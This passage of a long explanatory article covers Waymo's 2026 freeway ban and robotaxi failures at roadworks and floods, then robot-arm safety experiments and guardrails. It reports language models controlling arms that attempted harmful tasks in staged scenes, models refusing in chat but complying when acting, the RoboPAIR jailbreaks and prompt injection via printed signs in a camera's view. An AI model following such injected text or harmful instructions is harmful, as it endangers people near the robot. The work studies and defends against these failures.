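| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280; Waymo narrows its domain to reduce exposure to closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars drive through coned-off roadworks |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from California's freeways; Waymo pauses freeway rides in every market |
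| 17 November | The ban becomes public |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) is the source for the dates of Waymo's restriction and the three later entries. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports the eight earlier incidents and the exact size of the recall, 4,488 vehicles.

The DMV dates its restrictions to 11 November, but the public found out on 17 November, and some reports give that as the date of the ban. For example, Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the ban as a day old on 18 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restrictions apply to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit.

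Waymo also chose to stop freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order has no force. The company told Kelety (2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*) that this pause also began on 11 November. Waymo continues to run tests with a specialist behind the wheel and to provide more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. In late November, SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) described both the ban and the wider pause as current, and they appear to remain in force in early December.

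### A closure that isn't on the map

The restriction of 6 November probably resembled one of Waymo's measures from June, which identified planned construction zones in advance and reduced the chance of a car entering one. For such a limit to work, the road authority has to publish the closure, Waymo has to add it to the map, and the crew has to place the cones where and when the plan specified. The map will be wrong if the crew starts an hour early or closes a second lane.

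If a region had 40 freeway closures a night and a map correctly showed 95% of them, each car would have to recognise the other two for itself, or about 60 a month. Infobae says a sudden change to a road can leave a car's detailed map out of date, and the car then has to interpret moved cones, temporary barriers and workers' signals.

The June filing gives two reasons why Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the zone, and sometimes it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. A rule against entering closed lanes can't fix the first fault, because a car can't follow the rule if it doesn't recognise the closure. The certificate that a car is incapable of driving outside its domain has the same weakness whenever the domain's boundary can change overnight.

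A ban on all freeways avoids this problem. Freeways stay in place, so an ordinary road map is enough to enforce it. But the ban also covers the many miles of freeway where the cars drive well.

The incident on Interstate 280 shows another limit of maps. The police were conducting a traffic break. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes this as patrol cars weaving slowly across all lanes with their lights on, so that nobody passes while a crew clears debris or an accident. The closed part of the road moves with the patrol cars. Human drivers who have never seen a traffic break usually slow down and stay behind, as Hogan did, but the Waymo tried to pass. Hogan argues that driving is partly social behaviour and that written rules cover only some of it.

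California's new rules let police, firefighters or dispatchers create a temporary boundary by sending an "emergency geofencing message" that names an address, junction or set of coordinates. The company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. This should work for a burning building, but it is less suited to a traffic break, which may be over before anyone has sent the message. Hogan also notes that police may close a street and direct traffic onto a freeway, where the robotaxi isn't allowed to go.

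### Limits that depend on the weather

Waymo's trouble with floods began on 20 April in San Antonio, when an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept it into a creek. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to remove more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads from the cars' "approved scope of operation". This interim remedy covered 3,791 vehicles while engineers worked on a permanent one.

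The interim remedy failed in Atlanta a month later. An empty Waymo entered a flooded road on 20 May and stayed there for about an hour. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that one of its journalists, Rachael Knudsen, got stuck three times in another Waymo, and that a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo said the roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo used those alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet, and they came too late for a limit based on conditions to work.

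Waymo then paused service in Atlanta and other southern cities, six in all according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Some of these pauses were precautions based on forecasts. Service did not return to San Antonio until September, with quicker alerts about changing weather and software that Waymo says is better at detecting floodwater (CultureMap, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026).

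Waymo responded differently to two storms in San Francisco. Before the first, on 18 November, it followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road, but kept the service running. At least five cars got stuck on flooded streets, as Mayor Daniel Lurie confirmed in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), and Waymo stopped the service shortly after 11 am. Before the second storm, Waymo talked with the city for several days and stopped the service at 4 am on 23 November, ahead of the expected flooding. The company explained that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

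| Limit | Information it needs | Experience in 2026 | What riders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid closed lanes | Every closure, before a car reaches it | Three more entries within three days | Very little |
| Avoid all freeways | An ordinary road map | In force since 11 November | Faster routes in five markets |
| Avoid likely floods | Rain and water levels, in good time | Cars stuck in Atlanta and San Francisco | Some trips in bad weather |
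| Stop the whole service | A forecast and an early decision | Used before the storm of 23 November | Every trip |

The limits that rely least on the car's judgement inconvenience riders the most. That is a good argument for starting with a broad limit after a failure and relaxing it as evidence accumulates. In November, Waymo instead began with a narrow limit and moved to a broad one after its cars had entered more roadworks. A full stop also has to come early, because stopping the service after streets have flooded doesn't help a car that is already standing in water. Such a car can block traffic, as the robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout.

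### Fewer injuries and an imminent hazard

Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's latest figures for miles driven without a human at the wheel, which show 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. In June, Waymo put the reduction in crashes with serious or worse injuries at 92%, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

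Waymo produced all these figures, including the human benchmark that it considers comparable. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives some outside support for the trend. It analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more cars on the road. The analysis doesn't compare Waymo with human drivers.

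Even if the 95% figure is exactly right, the cars could be very dangerous in a rare situation. Suppose that human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance and a robotaxi fleet has 5. If one mile in 10,000 runs past a closed lane, and human crashes are spread evenly along the way, human drivers would have only 0.01 crashes at closures. A fleet 100 times as dangerous as people at closures would have one crash there. Its total would rise from 5 to 6, and the company could still advertise 94% fewer serious crashes.

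An average also doesn't show that a fault at roadworks mainly endangers the people who work there. Infobae reports that unions and road workers' associations worry about driverless cars near maintenance crews, because eye contact with a driver often prevents accidents.

Waymo stresses that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, but 11 entries are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if one entry in ten injured somebody, all 11 would pass without an injury about 31% of the time (0.9^11).

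The ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers also holds on open freeways. Freeway crash rates for Waymo and for human drivers would help settle this, but the headline figures combine all roads. The DMV was right not to wait for such data, because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered lanes where people were working and a June remedy hadn't prevented it.

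### One update for every car

Waymo owns its cars and can change the software in all of them, so one correction can reach thousands of cars, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake at a roadworks improves only their own driving. The June update took 13 days to reach every car capable of driverless operation. Stopping cars from going somewhere is much quicker than making them able to drive there, and the flood limits covered the whole fleet on the day of the accident.

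Some corrections take far longer to develop. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. According to AutoSpies, passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. The second November recall covers this fault, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, while Waymo is still working on a remedy for the closed freeway lanes.

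A fault in shared software is also present in every car. On 18 May, seven cars made much the same mistake, and nothing that happened to the first prevented the seventh from repeating it. An update can fail across the fleet too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. Waymo sent every affected car a fix, but most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the company said it had sent the fix.

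Trying new software on a few cars first is sensible but can easily miss a rare fault. Waymo's 4,488 cars had 11 recorded entries in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If every car was on the road every day, that is about one entry per 16,000 days of driving. At that rate, a week's trial with 45 cars, about 1% of the fleet, would have had roughly a 2% chance of producing at least one entry.

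The same arithmetic makes it hard for Waymo to earn its freeway permission back. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, but its public statement doesn't specify a number of tests or a maximum failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that entries had become ten times rarer, Waymo would need nearly half a million car-days of driving without one, which would take 100 test cars more than 13 years.

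Ordinary test drives therefore can't provide the proof in a reasonable time. Waymo would have to seek out roadworks with its specialists at the wheel, or stage closures on a test track with misplaced cones, missing signs and moving patrol cars. The DMV should ask for the results of such tests as well as a description of the new software, because all the cars already had the June update when they started driving into closed lanes again.

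## Five AI models given robot arms and dangerous tasks

An AI model can't refuse a dangerous task if it doesn't detect the danger, just as a Waymo can't obey a rule against entering closed lanes if it doesn't detect the closure. In November 2026, Robocurve, the company that had GPT-6 Astra stand bottles upright with robot arms, published RoboSpoof, an experiment on this weakness. Robocurve told five leading models, each controlling two real robot arms, to do five harmful things. According to ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026), the models attempted the task in 27% of trials with clear camera pictures and about 88% with blurred ones. When Robocurve altered the pictures to make the dangerous objects look harmless, the models attempted the task in 97% of trials.

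### Nine hundred trials with empty bottles

The fullest account is SecurityLab's *Одно мутное пятно на камере* (2026). The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model received pictures from three cameras, chose a movement, and got new pictures after every action. Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) adds that the cameras were low-resolution and that every model ran at its highest reasoning setting. The models also had instructions not to carry out harmful tasks.

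The five tasks were to stab an object that turned out to be a baby doll, put a power strip into water, pour water into a toaster, mix bleach with ammonia, and make someone a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. Robocurve counted only a refusal as correct. The bottles and cups were empty, and the power strip carried no current. Each model got each task 12 times with each kind of picture, for a total of 900 trials.

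A separate AI model judged whether the robot had attempted the task. Nobody checked where the objects ended up, so an arm that reached for the knife and dropped it could count as an attempt. The percentages measure how often the models decided to go ahead, not how often a person would have been hurt.

| Camera pictures | Attempts in 300 trials | What a careful model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 | Refuse |
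| Blurred | 263 | Stop, or ask for a better view |
| Altered | 291 | Probably go ahead, because the picture shows nothing wrong |

Gemini 4 Argon was much more cautious than the other four models. With blurred pictures, it attempted 45% of its tasks, while the others attempted between 97% and 100%. With altered pictures, it still made no attempt in nine of its trials (15%). The total across all five models was also nine, so the other four must have attempted all 240 of theirs.

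### Poor sight and unchanged values

The tests with altered pictures reveal the least about the models' judgement. The models saw an apple in place of the doll, so they had no reason to refuse to stick a knife in it. The 97% measures how completely they depend on their cameras, not their willingness to stab babies. An attacker would also need access to the robot's video. Anyone with that much access may be able to move the robot directly, as Laflamme could with the Unitree G1, and then the model's refusal makes no difference.

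Blurred pictures are more worrying because they can occur without an attacker, when a lens gets greasy or the light fades. They test what a model does when it doesn't know whether an action is safe. The models could no longer tell what some of the objects were, but in most trials they carried on. In the drink task, they tried to serve the contents of a bottle with an unreadable label 97% of the time.

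Poor sight can weaken refusals even if a model's values stay the same. Leaving aside models that stop because they are unsure, the chance of a refusal is roughly

P(refuses) = P(recognises the danger) × P(refuses a danger it has recognised)

In Robocurve's trials, the models held back 73% of the time with clear pictures and 12% of the time with blurred ones. A drop like this could happen because models recognise fewer dangers in blurred pictures, even if they are just as unwilling to do harm. As an example with invented numbers, a model might refuse 90% of the dangers it recognises. If it recognises 80% of dangers in clear pictures, it refuses 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If blurring cuts recognition to 14%, it refuses about 13% of the time.

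The models went ahead in 27% of trials with clear pictures. They may have recognised the danger every time and gone ahead anyway in those trials, or they may have missed some dangers and refused whenever they recognised one. Trials with clear pictures are the right place to look for a model that sees a danger and goes ahead, but a count of attempts can't distinguish between these explanations. That requires finding out what the model recognised.

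### Refusing in conversation but not in control

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra on dangerous tasks with a robot arm. A leading model says no when asked whether it would put a knife into a toy basket that children reach into, but it reaches for the knife when given the same instruction while controlling a robot arm. In 15 trials of three household tasks, Astra never refused, and it completed the harmful act four times.

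The researchers then tried a check that shows Astra the camera pictures before the first movement and asks whether it would carry out the instruction. Its answers would have stopped all 15 harmful instructions and none of the harmless ones used for comparison. So Astra could recognise these dangers from the pictures, but it didn't act on that ability while controlling the arm.

The paper traces much of the problem to the control software. This software limits movements that are too fast or out of bounds, and it lets the model give up on a goal that it can't achieve. But it gives the model no similar way to refuse a goal that it shouldn't pursue, and it never checks whether the instruction is acceptable. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which presents a framework for testing robots, likewise describes a guard that keeps the arms within their operating limits, but such limits would still allow a slow,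 smooth movement of a knife towards a doll.

Asking the model one question before it moves takes little effort, and the result is encouraging, though it comes from only 15 trials. The question only helps with dangers visible in the picture, so if the picture shows an apple, the model will presumably answer that the task is fine.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares how seven models behave in conversation and when controlling a robot, using both a real robot and a simulated copy of it. In one of the written versions, the model only had to give step-by-step instructions. In another, it was told that it controlled a robot and was asked to describe its plan. The paper concludes that the models' refusals do not carry over to robot control. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that refuses a request in chat will also refuse it when controlling a robot.

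### An earlier test with far fewer refusals

Robocurve had already run a similar experiment, RoboHarm, published on 18 September. In 2024, researchers had used an automated system called RoboPAIR to jailbreak robots run by language models into performing harmful acts. Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that it always succeeded. In RoboHarm, Robocurve gave the robots the harmful instructions directly.

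Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes the results. Astra, Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built for robots, each tried five tasks 20 times with unaltered pictures:

| Model | Refusals on safety grounds | Attempts | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
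| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

Fable refused every time to stab the baby doll but never refused any other task, including putting a screwdriver into a toaster and a can of compressed air on a burner. Astra stabbed the doll in 17 of its 20 trials, according to Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026). The doll task was the only one whose instruction named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test can't show which made Fable refuse.

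A failed task doesn't count as a refusal. MolmoAct2 completed very little because it was clumsy, and a more skilful version that attempted the same dangerous tasks would do more harm. Fable and Astra completed about 43% and 62% of their attempts, and their failures don't count as refusals either. Some failures had nothing to do with the models, because 25 of the 300 trials ended when an arm overheated.

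Fable and Astra together attempted 177 of their 200 tasks, or 89%. In November, five models, including these two, attempted only 27% with clear pictures. Part of the difference may come from the high reasoning settings or the instructions against harm. The tasks also changed, and a bottle labelled as bleach is easier to recognise as dangerous than a can on a burner. It isn't possible to tell from the two studies how much each change contributed. Blurring the pictures removed nearly all of the improvement for every model except Gemini.

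### Printed signs in the camera's view

A robot can also see its surroundings accurately and still follow the wrong person's instructions. In a study published on 6 August 2026, four researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design placed printed sheets of text in view of a robot arm's camera. Arab48 reports that the researchers tested four kinds of text on three models that process both images and language. The models came from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, whose model has openly available weights.

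Over 5,670 trials, the models differed in how easily the signs misled them, and some kinds of text often succeeded. This is indirect prompt injection, as in the calendar attack on Gemini, but here the attacker only has to put a piece of paper where the robot will see it. A sharper camera wouldn't help and might make the text easier to read.

The fault also differs from those in Robocurve's experiments, such as mistaking a doll for an apple. A model that obeys a sign may identify every object in the room correctly and still be wrong about who is allowed to give it orders. A robot shouldn't ignore all written text, because it needs to read the label on a bottle of bleach and a notice that says a floor is wet. It has to treat the text as information, not as a command from its operator.

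### Dangers that a camera can't show

Even perfect sight wouldn't be enough for some tasks. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* explains that a chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous wherever it comes from, while a robot has to judge whether an action that is reasonable in one situation is unsafe in another. For example, pouring water is fine with a pot but dangerous with a toaster, though in that case the camera shows the difference.

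In other cases, the danger depends on facts that the picture doesn't show. Lindahl (2025) describes a study in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* that tested language models in everyday settings, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home, and found that every model failed. The researchers based the harmful tasks partly on FBI reports about abuse that involves technology, including stalking with hidden cameras and tracking tags.

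Someone might ask a home robot to put a small tracking tag in a coat pocket. The tag could help the coat's owner find it later, or it could let the person asking follow the owner. The picture is the same in both cases, so the model would need information about whose coat it is and whether the owner agreed. It would annoy many people who lose things if it refused all such requests and help stalkers if it always complied.

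### What five staged scenes can show

All 900 RoboSpoof trials used the same five tasks, so the study provides good evidence about those scenes and much weaker evidence about the thousands of other things a robot might do in a kitchen. Twelve repeats are also too few to measure refusal rates precisely. If a model attempts a task all 12 times, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level, because a model with that rate would attempt all 12 about 5% of the time (0.78^12).

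All five tasks were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. The PromptShield Home test had the same weakness. A useful test for a robot's owner would include harmless tasks that look similar, such as cutting bread next to a doll. It would also try several degrees of blur, because a robot that stopped at every smudge would be useless and the 88% figure applies only to the blur that Robocurve chose.

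The props also make the results harder to interpret. A model that recognised the doll as a toy might reasonably see little harm in stabbing it, and one that noticed the bottles were empty could conclude that pouring from them was safe. Some of the 81 attempts with clear pictures may therefore have happened more because the model recognised the props correctly than because it judged the danger badly. No responsible researcher would use a real baby or real chlorine gas, so any test of this kind leaves some doubt about what the model took the props to be.

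Robocurve's business is testing robots, and alarming results bring it attention. It also offered travel grants for a workshop on robot safety at a conference in November. These are reasons for other groups to repeat the work, but not strong reasons to distrust the counts. For RoboHarm, the company published every trial, with logs and video from three cameras, and itself pointed out that MolmoAct2's failures reflected a lack of skill. Origo notes that the researchers also acknowledged using a small number of scenes and a single wording for each task.

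The large difference in attempts between clear and blurred pictures is probably the most reliable result. The models, tasks and instructions were the same in both conditions, so neither the choice of props nor the company's interests can easily explain why attempts more than tripled.

### What developers test themselves

Companies that build models for robots run their own safety tests. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark in which models judge hazards in written descriptions and pictures, including situations based on hospital injury reports. This kind of test can cover far more dangers than five tabletop scenes, and it doesn't require resetting props after each question.

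ASIMOV mainly measures whether a model recognises a danger when asked about it, while Robocurve measures how the model acts without that prompt. In its 15 trials, Astra refused nothing while controlling the arm, even though it would have answered every safety question correctly. A high score on safety questions is therefore only weak evidence that a robot will refuse dangerous tasks, though a low score is still a reason for concern.

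In November 2026, Google DeepMind also released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that the company trained it to notice people, babies, pets, and risks from fire and chemicals. Google says the model can identify hazards, refuse dangerous instructions and ask a person for help when necessary. When Robocurve blurred the pictures, the models it tested mostly did not ask for help. A buyer would need to know how often Gemini Robotics 2.5 asks when its lens is dirty, but RoboSpoof tested Gemini 4 Argon instead.

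Caroline Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, said the robot can also change its path in real time to avoid hazards, including when people are nearby. That would help prevent collisions, but it wouldn't stop a robot from following a dangerous instruction, such as one to put a knife into a child's toy basket.

Developers also choose which of their own tests to run and publish. The study that Lindahl describes calls for independent safety certification, like that for aircraft or medicines. For a robot run by a general model, a certificate would have to list the versions of both the model and the control software, because changing either could change what the robot refuses to do.

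## Checks placed between the model and the motors

A model may refuse a dangerous task when the camera picture is clear but accept it when the picture is blurred, so engineers also check the model's output before a robot acts on it. The check runs outside the model and can work even if the model has misjudged the scene or an attacker has taken it over. A laboratory's schema checks chemical orders in this way, but a moving robot needs more than a fixed list of permitted values, because the same command can be safe in one room and dangerous in the next.

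A check can examine a plan, such as "go to the kitchen, pick up the cup, pour", or a single movement command, such as "forward at half a metre per second". A movement command reveals almost nothing about the task, but an ordinary program can calculate where it will move the robot. A plan reveals more, and there is usually time to examine it.

### General rules for a particular room

Some of the researchers behind RoboPAIR, the system that jailbroke robots in 2024, have also built a defence. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, which turns general rules into precise constraints for the robot's surroundings:

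1. A developer writes general rules in English, for example "do not enter hazardous areas".
2. A separate language model receives these rules and the robot's map of nearby places and objects. It doesn't receive the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't influence it.
3. This model works out which rules matter here and writes them as formulas.
4. An ordinary program compares the robot's plan with the formulas.
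5. If the plan satisfies them all, it goes ahead. If not, RoboGuard replaces the whole plan with behaviour that satisfies the formulas, instead of correcting individual steps.

The formulas use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For example, `G(!goto(region_1))` means that the robot must never go to region 1, since G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not". A plan to visit region 3, take a picture and then visit region 1 breaks this rule at its last step, and a program can detect this without any judgement.

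Translating English rules into a formula used to be the hard part. According to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), roboticists in 2009 thought they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into robots because nobody knew how to program rules written in English. RoboGuard uses a language model to translate the rules, then enforces them with logic.

In tests with jailbreak attacks, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%, using one extra model query. The robot could still do all ten harmless tasks that Ravichandran and colleagues tried. Ten tasks is a small sample, though, since a system that blocked a quarter of all harmless tasks would still allow ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75^10).

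Later tests by other groups were much less favourable. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) found that RoboGuard accepted 39 of 100 unsafe commands and blocked about a quarter of safe ones (21 of 83). They were comparing it with their own system, so they had an interest in the result.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, had no competing product in their test. They gave a simulated household robot 300 harmless instructions and 300 harmful ones, and disguised the harmful ones with five kinds of jailbreak. With the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, the six defences they compared did as follows:

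| Defence | How it decides | Attacks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.9% | |
| AgentSpec | Compares each action with fixed rules | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| MADRA | Several language models debate the request | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | Adapts general rules to the scene | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | A trained classifier reads the request | 17.7% | 2.7% |
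| EMBGuard | A classifier trained on robot hazards reads the request | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| RoboSafe | A language model examines each action | 15.1% | 74.9% |

RoboGuard nearly halved the harm, but a simple classifier did better in both columns without using formal logic. RoboSafe prevented the most harm but left the robot close to useless for household work. When GPT-4o did the planning, RoboSafe blocked 91% of harmless tasks and added 22.8 seconds per task, compared with 7.6 seconds for RoboGuard and almost none for AgentSpec.

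RoboGuard intervened in only about 7% of the attacks, but harm fell by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to replanning, which requires the planner to produce a new plan after a violation. Their intervention count may leave out attacks that ended with an acceptable new plan, so the harm figure is probably the better measure.

Part of the gap between 2.3% and 23.7% must come from the tasks. The household instructions involved fires, electric shocks and poisoning, and there is no formula for a hazard unless someone has written a rule for it. Obi and colleagues criticize all such systems for catching only the hazards an engineer thought of.

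Giving a defence more information didn't reliably help. More attacks got past the two classifiers when they also received the robot's camera picture. The share getting past Llama Guard rose from 40% to 55%, perhaps because a picture of an ordinary kitchen makes a dangerous request look more ordinary.

### Every place a command could lead

Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, check movements instead of plans. Their filter calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in after a given number of steps. For a wheeled robot, the state is its position and direction. After k steps, the set is

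R_k = { x_k : x_(j+1) = f(x_j, u_j) + w_j, with x_0 ∈ X_0, u_j ∈ U_j and w_j ∈ W, for j = 0, …, k − 1 }

Here x is the state, u is the command, f describes how the robot responds to a command, and w is a disturbance such as a slipping wheel. X_0, U_j and W are the ranges of possible starting states, commands and disturbances.

Suppose the front of a robot is at 0 metres, give or take 5 centimetres, and the model commands half a metre per second for one second. If the real speed can be 10% higher or lower, the front will end up between 0.40 and 0.60 metres. With a wall at 0.55 metres, a check on only the expected position, 0.50 metres, would allow the command. Reachability analysis would reject it because part of the reachable set lies beyond the wall.

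The full procedure repeats many times during a journey:

1. The language model proposes the next few movements.
2. If an obstacle is nearby, the filter calculates the reachable set after each movement.
3. If none of the sets overlaps an obstacle, the robot makes the first movement and the cycle starts again.
4. If one does overlap, the filter adjusts the speeds and turns, a little at a time, to remove the overlap.
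5. If it can't find a safe version in time, the robot falls back on the last approved plan, which ends with a stop.

The last step makes a proof possible. The robot starts in a safe place, and every plan that the filter approves ends with the robot standing still. The robot therefore always has either a new safe plan or the rest of an old one, whatever the language model produces.

Engineers rarely have an exact formula for f. Hafez and colleagues instead recorded 600 steps of driving in an empty space and calculated from them a shape that must contain the true reachable set if their assumptions about the data hold. The shape is somewhat larger than the true set, so the filter will sometimes change a movement that would have been harmless. They don't report how often this happened.

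The filter was tested with GPT-4o on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and on a real model car called a JetRacer, and neither hit anything. A check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. GPT-4o could send at most 1.5 plans a second, so the filter was faster than the model. The filter also let the robot come within 10 centimetres of obstacles, while a simpler filter that looked only one step ahead needed a distance of 50 centimetres.

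### When to block "go forward"

The distance at which a filter has to block a forward command follows from school physics. Suppose the robot is already moving at speed v, and each approved command lasts for a time T before the next check. If the filter then blocks the next command, the brakes take a further time t to respond. With braking rate a and a margin m for errors in measuring distance, the filter must block "go forward" whenever the nearest obstacle is closer than

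d = vT + vt + v²/(2a) + m

For example, suppose commands last 0.5 seconds, the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, and the margin is 10 centimetres.

| Speed | Travel during the command | Travel before braking starts | Braking | Block if closer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.10 m | 0.06 m | 0.51 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 1.05 m |
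| 2 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.40 m | 1.00 m | 2.50 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the first two distances but quadruples the braking distance. At 1 metre per second, braking makes up less than a quarter of the total distance, so more frequent checks would help more than better brakes.

A robot's speed limit has to suit the range of its sensors. If this robot's sensor could detect obstacles only within 80 centimetres, the robot would have to travel no faster than about 0.78 metres per second to be able to stop before hitting one.

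The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 1.2 seconds from the start of the command to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.92 metres in that time, so the filter has to block the command when the person is almost 3 metres away. In a narrow hallway, a robot with this filter might hardly move when people are around.

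A check as slow as RoboGuard's can't watch these distances while the robot moves, so it has to finish before the robot sets off.

### What a proof leaves out

If the assumptions of Hafez and colleagues' theorem hold, the robot won't hit an obstacle even if the language model makes errors, has been jailbroken or outputs random numbers. Tests of a model's refusals can't establish this, because they cover only the cases somebody tried.

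But the theorem makes the strong assumptions that the robot senses every obstacle instantly and that the obstacles don't move. The simulated TurtleBot3 had a flat laser scanner that, in the house, took 19 measurements across 90 degrees, one every five degrees. Two metres ahead, neighbouring beams are about 17 centimetres apart, so a chair leg fits easily between them. A flat scanner also misses a tabletop above its beams and a cable below them. The proof covers only obstacles that the sensors detect, so it would still be correct if the robot hit the chair.

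The disturbances must also stay within the range the engineers assumed. A robot could slide further on a wet floor than it ever did in data recorded on a dry one. The robot must also be able to stop and stand still for as long as necessary. A wheeled robot can do this, but a two-legged one that loses power falls over. Popular Science reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and that the German company Neura Robotics is designing its robots to collapse on themselves instead of toppling onto somebody.

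RoboGuard's theorem guarantees only that the final plan satisfies the formulas, which a language model wrote from a map that may be wrong. If the map doesn't show that region 1 contains an open pit, RoboGuard may never produce the rule against going there, and without that rule, a plan that sends the robot into the pit will pass the check.

Filters that handle harder conditions can generally offer only measured results. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes one that protects a robot's whole arm and whatever it is holding. It uses a control barrier function, a number that stays positive as long as the robot is safe, and looks for commands that keep the number from falling below zero. The filter raised the share of simulated trials without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The robot also completed more tasks with the filter than without it, so a check doesn't always make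 a robot less useful.

Other researchers are trying to relax the assumptions. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) updates its constraints as obstacles move. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) extends reachability analysis to several robots and links the safety margin to the vision model's confidence. That link should help with a blurred lens if the model's confidence falls when its picture gets worse.

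A filter can also cause the model to perform badly, even when nothing collides. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that each correction changes the movement as little as possible but can still leave the arm in a position the model never encountered in training. The paper addresses this by training the model on more varied demonstrations.

### Stop buttons, light curtains and weak motors

For decades, factories have protected people from machines with safeguards that don't rely on the machine recognising a hazard. An emergency stop button halts the machine whatever its program is doing. A light curtain is a row of invisible beams in front of a dangerous area, and the machine stops when something breaks a beam. The curtain has to be far enough from the danger that the machine stops before a person reaches it. If the machine needs half a second to stop and people approach at 1.6 metres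 per second, that distance is at least 80 centimetres.

According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, describes three methods for robots that share a space with people. A person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can slow down or stop as people come closer, or its design can limit the force of any contact. The standard also divides robots into two classes based on mass, maximum force and maximum speed, according to the safety-equipment maker IDEC.

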